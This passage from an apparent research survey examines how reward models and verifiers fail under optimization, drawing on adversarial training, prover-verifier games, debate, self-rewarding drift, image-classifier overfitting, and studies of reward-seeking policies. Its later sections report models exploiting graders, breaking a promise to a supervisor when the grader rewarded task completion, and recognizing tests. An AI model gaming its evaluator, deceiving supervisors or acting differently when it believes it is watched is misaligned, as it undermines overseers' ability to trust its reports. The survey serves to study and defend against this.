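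This result complicates Gao and colleagues' estimate, which describes a policy that continues from round to round. Their calculation puts the policy back on the steep part of the curve whenever it gets a new reward model, but a policy that has collapsed onto a few responses cannot benefit from one. Restarting the policy each round avoids the collapse but gives up the accumulated distance that the β·d·log k term depends on. Shorter rounds that end before the gold score falls might avoid the collapse and keep the distance. Wolf and colleagues did not test them, since all their rounds had the same length.

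### Searching for failures on purpose

The ordinary loop uncovers an exploit only after a policy has stumbled on it. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, instead trained a separate policy to look for exploits. It needs a target reward model R₁ and a second reward model R₂, both scaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For a response y to a prompt x, this adversary earns

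R₁(x, y) − λ·R₂(x, y), if R₁(x, y) is above a threshold T(x)

where T(x) is the average score that the target gives to the starting policy's responses. Below the threshold, the adversary earns R₁(x, y) minus a constant large enough to make every such response worse than any above it. The researchers tried values of λ from 8 to 12, so a low score from the second model counts for far more than a very high score from the target.

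The method depends on the second model being right when the two strongly disagree. In a test with a gold model, disagreement had almost no correlation with the gold score for ordinary responses (−0.05). For the adversary's responses, where disagreement was much larger, the correlation was −0.70. This suggests that disagreement is more useful for finding bad responses than as a penalty on every response during policy training.

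The researchers can then label responses without human annotators. They keep a response if it beats the threshold and the disagreement is more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for ordinary responses. They pair it with an ordinary response that the target scores above average, and label the ordinary one as better. They add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original data, train a new reward model from scratch, and attack that model too. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the final policy worse, perhaps because the adversary's responses resemble one another.

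The attack also succeeded against three large public reward models. The table shows how often human annotators found the adversary's response worse than an ordinary response that the reward model had scored lower. The last column gives this rate for a policy trained well past its best point against the same reward model. The annotators judged only 50 pairs for each method.

| Reward model | An exploit it rewarded | Trained adversary | Overtrained policy |
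|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2, 27B | Repeating the prompt | 100% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron, 70B | Gibberish inside a long text | 83% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4, 340B | Leaving out punctuation | 79% | 18% |

Policies trained against the corrected reward models kept improving on the starting policy for two to three times as many steps as usual. Their best results were only slightly better than before, so the main benefit was more leeway to stop training late. Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, rose only from 83.3 to 84.0 percent, which would hardly have revealed the difference in robustness. The whole procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training.

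The adversary gets little reward for a response that fools both reward models, so the models' shared errors remain after training. Exploits found for one of the public models also transferred weakly or not at all to the others, as expected from a search for disagreement. This adversarial training therefore mostly removes errors specific to one model, which an ensemble also reduces.

A reward model may not learn much from examples of its failures. Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, fine-tuned eight reward models on a mixture of general preferences and pairs in which one response had a deliberate flaw, such as a missing caveat in legal advice. On each model's weakest categories, the share of pairs it ranked correctly rose by 2 to 17 points, about 7 on average. They gained 21 points without retraining, by finding the direction in the model's internal features that separates flawed from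 sound responses and removing it from the final scoring layer. The fine-tuning used only about 160 flawed pairs, and a language model had written the flaws on request, so training on thousands of real exploits may help more than this result suggests.

### Verifiers trained alongside the policy

On tasks with known answers, labels are easy to get, and the verifier can learn from the policy's mistakes throughout training. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a verifier this way on grade-school mathematics. The verifier is a small model that estimates whether a solution is correct. A larger model, the prover, writes solutions in one of two roles, chosen at random. The helpful prover is rewarded for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and the sneaky prover for wrong solutions that convince it. A solution that fits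 the role (correct for helpful, wrong for sneaky) always earns more than one that doesn't, and among solutions that fit, those with higher verifier scores earn more.

Training alternates between the two models. In each round, the verifier trains on a balanced mixture of solutions from earlier provers, and then the prover trains against the new verifier. The sneaky prover acts as the strong search, and the labels come from the known answers.

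Over the rounds, the verifier became harder to fool, even by attacks that were not in its training, and the helpful prover became more accurate. The prover was still less accurate than one trained only to get the right answer, a gap the researchers call a legibility tax. But people with limited time could check the helpful prover's solutions more reliably. Training for correctness alone produced solutions that people found hard to follow.

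A verifier trained in alternating rounds is always one round behind the policy. *V₁* (2026) removes the delay by training one model as solver and verifier at the same time. At each step, the model writes several solutions to a problem and is trained on them in both roles. The verifier earns a reward only if its score is within 0.2 of the truth, which is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one, so a cautious score of 0.5 earns nothing. Joint training can still go wrong, for instance when the verifier earns easy rewards by rejecting obviously bad solutions. With safeguards against this, the model solved more problems on the first attempt than one trained by reinforcement learning alone.

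*V₁* does not separate the effect of updating the verifier from the effect of having one. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) more directly compares a frozen verifier with one updated alongside the policy. Freezing the verifier lowered results on all five benchmarks. The frozen verifier's error rate rose as the policy improved, while the updated verifier's fell.

### Debate with a trained critic

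Debate training leaves the judge as it is and trains a critic to point out what the judge would miss. In experiments by Kenton and colleagues, debate closed about 45 percent of the gap in peak accuracy between ordinary training against the judge and training on correct answers. The correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth held steady much longer than without a critic.

The critic has to learn alongside the solver. In preliminary runs with a frozen critic, accuracy was no better than with no critic, and sometimes worse. This supports training on what the search currently finds, even though the component being trained is not the evaluator. But with joint training, only half of each batch improves the solver, and the researchers had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable.

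The frozen judge also limits what the critic can achieve. When Kenton and colleagues used correct answers to train the critic to classify solutions as right or wrong, it learned to classify them accurately. When they instead rewarded it for convincing the judge of the right verdict, it improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge was too hard to sway or its verdicts too noisy.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that, on programming and logic tasks, debate produced better reward labels only if the critic could tell right from wrong answers better than the judge could alone. Most of the improvement came from the critic's opening position, and rebuttals made no difference. Kenton and colleagues found that a rebuttal helped their weakened judge, but they measured its effect over a whole training run, whereas Elasky and colleagues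 did not train the debaters. Kenton and colleagues also discuss a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the solver became more accurate but the critic increasingly won with spurious objections. They attribute the difference partly to an easier set of problems, on which the solver and judge had little left to learn.

### When the labels are wrong

Human labels are the main expense of repeated retraining, which *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes as effective but costly and slow. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong et al., 2024) gives a recipe for groups that cannot afford to collect human feedback during training. It replaces the annotators with a preference model trained on public datasets. Retraining can then correct the policy's reward model only where the preference model is right, and a strong optimizer may find outputs that both models misjudge.

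People make mistakes too. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 63 percent of comparisons. The crowdworkers often preferred responses with broken web links, which they could have detected by clicking them. In Kirchner and colleagues' experiments, people became less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's solutions as training went on.

More rounds cannot repair an error in the labels. If annotators prefer a persuasive wrong answer to an honest one 60 percent of the time, Bradley-Terry training will give the wrong answer a lead of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4 points, and more labels of the same kind will only make that estimate more precise. If 75 percent of annotators recognized the wrong answer and preferred the honest one, the wrong answer would instead trail by about 1.1 points. Each round therefore removes the exploits that most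 annotators recognize and leaves the policy with the rest.

This objection is strongest for tasks such as advice or research, where the correct answers aren't known. One reply is to give annotators more help as the policy improves, which is the purpose of a trained critic. Another is to train the policy to write answers that people can check, as Kirchner and colleagues did. But they needed known answers to train the prover and verifier, and Kenton and colleagues warn that in subjective domains a judge may find it much harder to tell persuasive arguments from sound ones.

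### Cycles, forgetting and a stronger search later

Each correction also changes what the policy does next. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, notes that training pushes a policy towards situations where the verifier is wrong, so a single correction stops working after another round of training.

In the worst case, retraining the reward model on each new policy's outputs brings back errors that earlier rounds had fixed. Suppose a reward model overrates both long answers and flattering ones. The first policy writes long answers, annotators mark them down, and the second reward model penalizes length. The second policy therefore writes short, flattering answers. If the third reward model is trained only on these, it will learn to penalize flattery but not length, and the next policy can return to long answers.

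Keeping the old data prevents this cycle. Bukharin and colleagues add each round's exploits to a growing dataset, and Kirchner and colleagues mix in solutions from earlier provers. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, proxies trained on pooled labels did better, which fits the same explanation, although those proxies also had more data.

Pooling the data does not guarantee that the loop converges. Wolf and colleagues call a reward model stable if retraining it on the outputs of a policy optimized against it would give the same model. An existing theorem shows that repeated retraining converges to such a model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's outputs. Reinforcement learning generally violates the second condition, because a slight change in the scores can make an entirely different response the best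 one.

The experiments give little sign of cycling so far. Kenton and colleagues matched solvers with critics from points 5 percent of the training run apart. If the players had been cycling, win rates should have kept shifting, but they were fairly stable after about 40 percent of training. A cycle much longer than 5 percent of the run would be harder to see in this test.

The problem is harder if the deployed optimizer is stronger than the one in the training loop. In every round of Wolf and colleagues' experiments, the distribution of proxy scores moved closer to the distribution of gold scores until the policy's outputs resembled the latest training data. The two distributions separated again as the policy moved past that point. The reward models that withstood Bukharin and colleagues' adversary also allowed longer policy training, but not unlimited training. A reward model that withstands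 one attack may still fail against another, as is known to happen with image classifiers trained on adversarial inputs.

Kirchner and colleagues build this restriction into their definition of a sound verifier, which must reject every wrong solution from provers in the same model family as the helpful prover. In practice, they test the verifier only against attacks of limited strength. They prove that an ideal version of the game produces a sound verifier, but the proof assumes that the prover can be any function from problems to solutions, a range no trained network can match.

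A company can run the loop again whenever its optimizer improves, which is reasonable if it can pay for new labels each time. Like a limit on the search, though, this does not protect a published reward model.

### Drift without outside labels

Self-rewarding optimization saves the cost of labels by having one language model write several answers, judge them, and train on its own preferences. The judge changes with every update, but no outside evidence corrects it. Wang and colleagues warn that an evaluator and a policy that adapt to each other can end up sharing blind spots instead of removing them.

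Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, measured when this happens. They define self-reward fidelity as the share of a model's own answers on which its verdict matches an outside judge's. They used GPT-5 as the judge, and lowered the fidelity of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a safety task by flipping some of its verdicts.

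With no flipped verdicts, initial fidelity was 84.8 percent. Three iterations then raised answer quality, as scored by GPT-5, from 89.9 to 92.2 percent. At a fidelity of 80.6 percent, quality hardly changed. At 72.1 percent, it dropped by 13.3 points, and at 17 percent, it fell to 11.6 percent. The threshold differed for a smaller model, so these figures are not a general safety limit.

To separate the effect of bad labels from that of the loop, the researchers ran a second version with the judge frozen after the first update. At a fidelity of 72.1 percent, the first update lowered quality by only about half a point in both versions. Over the next two iterations, quality fell by another 12.8 points when the model kept judging itself, but by only 0.1 with the frozen judge. At 17 percent fidelity, it fell by another 48.8 points when the model kept judging itself and 6.0 with the frozen judge.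 Most of the decline therefore came from the judge getting worse along with the policy.

In *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap*, freezing the verifier made results worse, which seems to contradict this. But that method filters the samples it uses to update the verifier, and self-rewarding also worked for Zhu and colleagues when fidelity was high. An evaluator can improve by changing with the policy if the new training signal is mostly right, but it gets worse if errors in the signal carry over into the next round.

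A developer may not notice when fidelity is about to fall, because fidelity depends on the prompts as well as the model. Zhu and colleagues reordered the training questions so that those on which the model's verdicts disagreed most with GPT-5's came first. After three iterations, a 3-billion-parameter model's answer quality had dropped from 88.6 to 39.9 percent, with no change to the training method.

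The proposed remedy uses a small set of test cases to find which weight changes would most affect the model's verdicts, and removes those changes from each update. This made training considerably more stable under the attacks tested. It also makes the judge partly fixed again, so the policy may still be able to exploit mistakes the judge made at the start.

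## Does robustness to a weak search carry over to a strong one?

A developer who trains an evaluator on its own failures needs to decide how strong a search to use to find them. A short search takes little enough compute to run at every update, and it is enough for training if the resulting evaluator also withstands long searches. Otherwise, the evaluator looks sound throughout training but fails in use, as the energy models trained with 100 sampling steps did.

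The clearest controlled evidence comes from image classifiers. Researchers trained the same network on the same images, once against a one-step search and once against a many-step search, then tested each version against both searches. Most of this work dates from 2017 to 2022 and used small networks, but experiments on language models rarely change only the length of the search.

### One step against many

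An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, often too small for people to notice, that makes a classifier give the wrong answer. Let L be the classifier's loss on an image x with the correct label y, and let θ be its weights. Adversarial training aims for

min over θ of the average, over training images, of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where the perturbation δ may change each pixel by at most ε. A common choice for ε is 8 levels on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. The inner maximum is a search for the version of the image that the classifier handles worst, and the outer minimum trains the classifier on that version.

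Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network. The cheapest approximation, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step:

δ = ε · sign(∇L)

Here ∇L is the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel. Each pixel moves by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss, according to the slope at the original image. If the loss were linear over the whole permitted range, this step would maximize it exactly.

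Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps of size α:

x_new = clip(x_old + α · sign(∇L(x_old)))

PGD recomputes the gradient after each step and moves any pixel that has left the permitted range back to its edge. With PGD-7, which takes seven steps, each training update needs eight gradient computations, seven for the search and one for the weights. FGSM needs two, so training with PGD-7 takes about four times as much computation.

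In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2018) trained a network on CIFAR-10 in three ways. The table gives its accuracy on test images.

| Trained on | Unmodified images | One-step perturbations | Many-step perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified images | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| One-step perturbations | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Many-step perturbations | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

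The network trained on one-step perturbations withstood almost all of them, but many-step perturbations fooled it on every image. The network trained with seven steps got 50.0 percent of images right against a seven-step search and 45.8 percent against a 20-step search. Nearly tripling the number of steps lowered its accuracy by only about four points, so robustness to a moderately strong search did carry over to a stronger one.

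In the table, the network trained on one-step perturbations was more accurate on perturbed images than on unmodified ones. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2017) had described this effect in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* and called it label leaking. The search uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, and a one-step perturbation is so predictable that the network can learn to infer the label from it. They recommended computing the perturbations without the correct label. A reward model trained on one adversary's responses could similarly learn to recognize the adversary's style without learning what is wrong with the responses.

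### A sudden collapse

One-step training often works for a while before it fails. *Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer* (2021) compares a network's outputs on one-step and many-step perturbations during training. The outputs hardly differ at first, but later the gap between them suddenly widens. In a network trained with PGD-7, the gap stays stable.

In *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021), accuracy against one-step perturbations jumped at around epoch 13 (the thirteenth pass through the training data), and accuracy against PGD-10 dropped. In a similar experiment in *Multi-stage Optimization based Adversarial Training* (2021), accuracy against PGD-7 fell to almost zero after 19 epochs.

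Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting. In ordinary overfitting, a network does well on its training images and badly on new ones, but here accuracy against one-step perturbations rises on new images too. A developer who tested only with the search used in training would therefore mistake the collapse for an improvement. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* describes the network as overfitted to the weaker attack, and reports the same collapse with a different one-step method.

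An invented example with a single pixel shows how training can defeat the search and leave the error in place. Let δ run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the largest permitted change, and suppose the loss is at first L(δ) = δ. One full step lands on δ = 1, where the loss is 1, and training lowers the loss there. It could do so by flattening the whole line, which would be real robustness. But it could also bend the line into

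L(δ) = 4δ(1 − δ)

The slope at δ = 0 is still positive, so the one-step search still jumps to δ = 1, where the loss is now 0. A search with steps of 0.25 reaches δ = 0.5 after two steps, where the loss is 1, as high as before. The flat line and the curve give the same training loss, so one-step training does not favour the flat one.

Kim, Lee and Lee (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, found this pattern in real networks. After the collapse, a network could classify an image correctly under the full perturbation but wrongly under a smaller one in the same direction. *Single-step Adversarial training with Dropout Scheduling* (2020) measured how effective the one-step perturbations were during training on handwritten digits. Their effectiveness rose at first and then fell rapidly, after which the network was training on examples that were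 no longer difficult for it.

### Cheap remedies

*Multi-stage Optimization based Adversarial Training* found that using more steps effectively avoids the collapse. But Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) showed in *Fast is better than free* that one step can be enough if the developer is careful. They started each search from a random point in the permitted range and used a step of 10/255, slightly more than the ε of 8/255. The trained network got 46 percent of CIFAR-10 images right against a 50-step search. A network trained with a step of 16/255 got none right. They also checked accuracy against PGD on a few training images during training, and stopped if it suddenly fell.

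This is the strongest case for training on weak search, but it holds only if the developer still runs a strong search now and then, because nothing else would have revealed the collapse. Checking a small sample takes far less compute than running strong search at every update. The two camps may therefore disagree less than they seem to, since both need strong search, one for training and the other at least for testing.

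*Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) partly explains why such a small change in the settings matters. It studied a method that takes one step per epoch but keeps the perturbations from earlier epochs. Larger steps strengthened the method's search up to a point, beyond which accuracy against PGD fell to nearly zero. The images with the steepest loss caused this collapse. With steps of 15/255 and 18/255, training collapsed on subsets of steep images but not on subsets of flatter ones. Adapting the step size to each image allowed larger steps overall without a collapse.

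The data also affect whether the collapse occurs. In *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022) caused it by adding features to ordinary photographs. These features helped the network classify images but were not enough to make it robust. The same one-step search can therefore be safe with one dataset and fail with another. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues still called the mechanisms "poorly understood", and a developer cannot tell from a search's design whether training with it will be safe.

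### Searches that an evaluator can defeat without improving

How much of this applies to reward models depends on how the weak search works. FGSM follows the classifier's gradient, so training the classifier can change where the search goes. In best-of-n, the policy generates the candidates, so the same bad responses keep appearing however the reward model changes, and the only way to avoid selecting them is to score them lower than the alternatives. Training a reward model on best-of-n failures may not correct its errors on responses that are never sampled, but it can't hide an error by changing which responses are sampled.

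Reinforcement learning lies between the two. Razin and colleagues' result implies that it makes slow progress against a reward model that gives nearly equal scores to all the policy's usual responses. Such a reward model could withstand a short reinforcement learning attack and still badly overrate responses that a longer one would reach.

When adversarial training of a reward model ends because the attack stops working, either the errors are gone or the attack can no longer find them. Bukharin and colleagues' corrected reward models also let ordinary policies train for longer before their quality fell. This is better evidence that errors were removed than the attack's failure is, because it comes from a search that the corrections did not target.

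### Three kinds of pressure on process reward models

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, tested three process reward models for mathematics using fixed changes to solutions, a targeted search and ordinary reinforcement learning. Two were Skywork models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and the third was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The Skywork models estimate the chance of success, so a solution gets the score of its last step. The Qwen model looks for the first error, so a solution gets the score of its lowest-scoring step.

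The researchers tested the two 7-billion-parameter models on the fixed changes, which involved no search. Some changes altered only the wording of a solution, and others made it wrong. Rewording lowered the average score by only 0.01 for Qwen and 0.02 for Skywork, on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing the numbers in the question, so that the solution no longer fitted it, lowered the average by 0.85 for Qwen and 0.45 for Skywork. Inserting a false assumption lowered it by 0.78 and 0.15. Qwen looks like the safer evaluator on these last two tests, though it still gave high scores to many of the solutions with a false assumption.

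The targeted search used each model's gradients to raise the scores of eight flawed solutions to problems from AIME 2024, a difficult American mathematics competition. For the reinforcement learning, the researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on AIME 2024 problems with GRPO, using only the process reward model's score as the reward.

| Reward model | Flawed solutions, original score | After targeted search | Reward during GRPO | Accuracy during GRPO |
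|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B | 0.24 | 0.95 | from about 0.1 to over 0.8 | at most 3–4% |
| Skywork 7B | 0.29 | 0.35 | not run | not run |
| Qwen 7B | 0.66 | 0.44 | 1.0 within 100 steps | fell to 0% |

The targeted search exposed a real weakness in the small Skywork model. What it found also worked on eight flawed solutions to the following year's problems, raising their average score from 0.31 to 0.92. The larger Skywork model resisted the search much better, but without a reinforcement-learning run, we don't know whether it would also resist a stronger optimizer.

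The Qwen model is the only one that went through all three tests. It fully withstood the targeted search, but later gave full marks to a policy that got nothing right. Tiwari and colleagues attribute its resistance to the worst-step rule, under which raising one step's score pushes another's below the threshold. But the targeted search could only add text to solutions that already contained a mistake, while the policy could write anything. The policy could therefore reach high-scoring responses that the targeted search could not, even though it had no access to the gradients. Ranking the two searches by how much information they had about the evaluator would have put them in the wrong order.

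If a search meant to raise the evaluator's score lowers it instead, that suggests the search was not working well, so the result is only weak evidence that the evaluator is robust.

The policy in the reinforcement-learning runs solved only 3 to 4 percent of the problems, so it might not have improved much even with a perfect reward. The runs show that the rise in reward did not reflect real improvement, but they don't show how a policy capable of solving these problems would have fared.

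Tiwari and colleagues then reworded the trained policy's solutions, leaving the mathematics unchanged, to see how much of its reward came from style. On AIME 2025 problems, the small Skywork model's average score was 0.246 for the untrained policy and 0.641 for the trained policy. Rewording lowered the trained policy's score to 0.472, a drop equal to 43 percent of the gain from training.

In the first test, rewording had lowered Skywork's scores by only 0.02 on average. That test used the larger Skywork model, so the comparison isn't exact, but the difference probably arose because optimization had filled the solutions with wording that the reward model overrated. Style can have almost no effect on a reward model's scores for ordinary solutions and still greatly raise its scores for solutions that a search selects. A developer cannot detect this by testing fixed perturbations of ordinary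 solutions, however many they try.

### Policies that have learned about their grader

The searches discussed so far find errors by trial, by sampling or by following a gradient. A capable policy may also have beliefs about how its work will be graded, and act on them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader may be a reward model, a test in an evaluation or a monitor in deployment.

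Reward-seeking is hard to observe, because a model that aims to please the grader and one that does what its developers want behave alike whenever the grader is right. The researchers separated the two by changing the model's beliefs. They fine-tuned one copy on thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles and internal memos, according to which the grader prefers some feature f and another authority D prefers the opposite. A second copy learned the reverse. The gap is then

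rate of f when the grader prefers f and D prefers not-f − rate of f when the grader prefers not-f and D prefers f

A positive gap means that behaviour follows the grader. The second authority is needed because a model that learned only about the grader's taste might infer that users share it, and models made such inferences in preliminary trials.

The features were harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. The grader's rivals were users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. The researchers applied the method to four checkpoints (saved versions) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training, with 36 fine-tuned copies of each. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early to the late checkpoints against all three rivals, though the growth was clear on some evaluations and uncertain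 on others. Gaps between the rivals changed relatively little.

The next experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but can finish the work only by using it. An early checkpoint broke the promise 40 percent of the time after learning that the grader rewards finished tasks and the leadership wants honesty, and 24 percent of the time after learning that the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants finished tasks. For a late checkpoint, the figures were 87 and 9 percent, so the effect of these beliefs grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

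Models that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests showed larger gaps too. On one style feature, the average gap rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5, another open model. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, notes that these results match the trainers' impression of how thoroughly each model had adopted cheating.

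Reinforcement learning did not have this effect in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project that repeated the experiment on Olmo 3. Olmo 3 is an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. One small replication on a different model does not overturn the o3 result, but it suggests that the outcome depends on the model or the training.

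None of these experiments measured evaluator robustness, but they give reason to doubt that what a weak search finds predicts what a strong policy will do. A trial-and-error search usually reaches an error through intermediate responses that already score slightly better. A policy that can use information about what the grader checks might go directly to an error that no such path leads to, and the weak search would never have produced an example for the evaluator to learn from.

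Correcting the evaluator may also change less than it seems to. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against bad behaviour may only update a reward-seeking model's beliefs about what earns reward in that setting. If a developer adds a penalty for some exploit, the policy may stop using the exploit only where it expects the corrected evaluator. But the late checkpoint's record of 9 percent shows that a policy that follows its grader so closely behaves fairly well when it believes the grader rewards honesty. This makes a correct evaluator more valuable, at least where the policy expects to be graded.

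### Why training may favour such policies

Researchers are beginning to study which training pressures make traits like reward-seeking more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring these pressures.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) isolates one of these pressures, selection, in which responses with a trait earn more reward and so become more common. The experiment trained a model on grade-school mathematics, adjusting only the layers after the one where features of its internal activity were measured. A given response therefore kept the same feature values, and only the mix of responses could change. Features that correlated positively with reward at the start generally grew and those that correlated negatively generally shrank, levelling off after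 three to five steps. The reward depended only on correct answers, so a trait can spread without being rewarded itself.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how the variety of training tasks could affect which behavior becomes common first. Suppose one response in 1,000 uses a trick that works in only one environment, and each batch from that environment multiplies the trick's odds by e^0.5. One response in a million reasons about the grader, which helps a little in every environment and multiplies its odds by e^0.1 per batch. With only that one environment, the trick reaches even odds after about 14 batches and grader reasoning after about 138. With 100 environments in rotation, the trick takes about 1,380 batches, while grader reasoning still takes about 138.

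*Physics of RL* uses a more developed toy model to support the same hypothesis, that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking likelier. In that model, reward-seeking can become dominant with enough diversity, even if it starts out very rare. If the hypothesis is correct, trying to make up for a weak search by running it in many different environments would expose more of the evaluator's errors, but it might also produce policies that are better at finding the ones that remain.

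### Where transfer is plausible

Robustness can carry over when the weak search already reaches the same kinds of error as the strong one. The seven-step classifier met this condition. Both the 7-step and the 20-step search had to stay within 8 brightness levels of the original image, and seven steps were enough to find most of the kinds of error possible within that range. The extra steps only searched the same range more thoroughly. Reinforcement learning on text has no such limit unless a developer imposes one, so more steps can keep leading to new kinds of response.

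If the weak search works by sampling, it must also produce an exploit often enough for the exploit to appear among the labelled outputs. An exploit that occurs once in a million samples will rarely be labelled, even if the strong search later makes it common.

Even if a weak search finds an error once, training can then steer the search elsewhere, as happened with FGSM. A developer can check for this with the comparison from *Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer*, running both the weak search and the strong one on a small sample at intervals. While the two find equally bad failures, the weak search is a reasonable substitute for the strong one, which takes more compute. When the weak search starts to miss failures that the strong one still finds, further training against the weak search teaches the evaluator little about the remaining errors.

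Robustness to a weak search is least likely to carry over when the strong optimizer can do things the weak one cannot, such as write a whole response instead of adding to one, or reason about the grader. Reasoning about the grader may also make comparisons between the two searches unreliable. In some of the transcripts that Højmark and colleagues collected, models recognized a question about the grader's preferences as a test and chose the answer they thought was expected. If a policy behaves well because it recognizes a test, the developer learns little about which of the evaluator's errors it would exploit in deployment.

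## Can failure under strong search be foreseen?

Developers usually have to approve an evaluator before they run the strong optimizer against it. The standard test measures how well the evaluator agrees with people on a fixed set of responses. *Judge's Verdict* (2025), for example, tested 54 language-model judges this way. The scores of 36 judges correlated with human scores at 0.80 or higher, and 27 of those judges also earned the paper's top rating. Such a test would be enough if accuracy on ordinary responses predicted accuracy on the responses an optimizer selects.

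### A rare error in a large search

Suppose an evaluator ranks every response correctly except for one in a thousand, which is bad but gets the highest score of all. A random pair contains such a response about 0.2 percent of the time, so the evaluator is right on 99.8 percent of pairs. Best-of-n fails whenever at least one of the n draws is an overrated response, which happens with probability

1 − 0.999^n

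Suppose an evaluator severely overrates one response in 1,000. The chance that a sample of n responses includes at least one of these is 1.6 percent for n = 16, 9.5 percent for n = 100 and 63 percent for n = 1,000. A second evaluator that misorders one pair in five would score far lower on a test of pairwise accuracy. But if it only confuses responses of nearly equal quality, best-of-1,000 sampling will still pick a good one almost every time.

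Average error can also make an evaluator look worse than it is. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that adding the same constant to every score makes all the scores wrong but does not change which response scores highest. Wolf and colleagues also object to averages, because comparing the mean proxy score with the mean gold score, as researchers usually do, can hide disagreement about the highest-scoring responses, which matter most in optimization.

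Labelling more random responses is an inefficient way to find a rare error. If a developer labels m random responses and finds no overrated ones, the error rate could still be as high as about 3/m, at 95 percent confidence. Keeping the failure rate of best-of-1,000 below 5 percent requires an error rate below about one in 20,000, and confirming that takes about 60,000 labels.

Labelling only the responses that the search selects takes far fewer labels. The developer can run best-of-1,000 on 100 prompts and label the 100 selected responses, about 63 of which will be bad if the error rate is one in a thousand. This takes 100,000 samples but only 100 labels. A developer can therefore foresee failure under best-of-n by running the search on a small scale.

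Failure under reinforcement learning is harder to test for in advance, because the responses that matter don't exist until someone has trained the policy. Checking 100 best-of-n winners would probably miss an error that is very rare at first and becomes common only during training.

### Agreement across prompts and choices within a prompt

A judge whose scores have a respectable correlation with reference scores can also be of little use for selection, even among four candidates. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. The responses came from two Llama models, and the dataset included a reference score for each response. Across all the responses, GPT-5's scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores.

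To measure how much the judge helped, Landesberg used

recovery = (quality of the judge's pick − quality of a random pick) / (quality of the best response − quality of a random pick)

averaging each quality over the prompts. Recovery was only 21.0 percent. The judge picked the best response 31.6 percent of the time, when guessing would have done so 25 percent of the time.

The correlation was misleading because differences between prompts accounted for 74 percent of the variance in the judge's scores and 81 percent in the reference scores, while best-of-n compares only responses to the same prompt. After subtracting each prompt's average, Landesberg found a correlation of 0.27.

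In an invented example, two responses to an easy prompt have true qualities of 0.9 and 0.8, and two responses to a hard prompt have 0.2 and 0.1. The judge scores them 0.8, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2. The overall correlation between score and true quality is 0.96, yet the judge picks the worse response for both prompts.

Coarse scores made selection harder. The judge used only about 20 different values and gave both responses the same score in 67 percent of pairs. In a separate test on 7,000 pairs, Landesberg asked the judge to compare the two responses directly. Ties fell from 59.8 to 3.9 percent, and recovery rose from 21.1 to 61.2 percent. But in a stricter best-of-4 test with a fixed token budget, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each response separately.

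An easier test set can also make a judge look better. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful response to each set of responses, the overall correlation rose to 0.82 and recovery to 67.2 percent, although the judge was no better at telling similar responses apart.

Landesberg also compared five judges on 500 prompts. The ordinary correlation ranked them in the same order as recovery did, from GPT-5.2 (correlation 0.87, recovery 69.4 percent) down to Llama 3.3 70B (0.31 and 18.6 percent). The within-prompt correlation swapped two of them. With only five judges, the ordinary correlation's match with recovery could be luck, but it suggests that this measure may be adequate for choosing between judges even when it overstates how much any of them helps.

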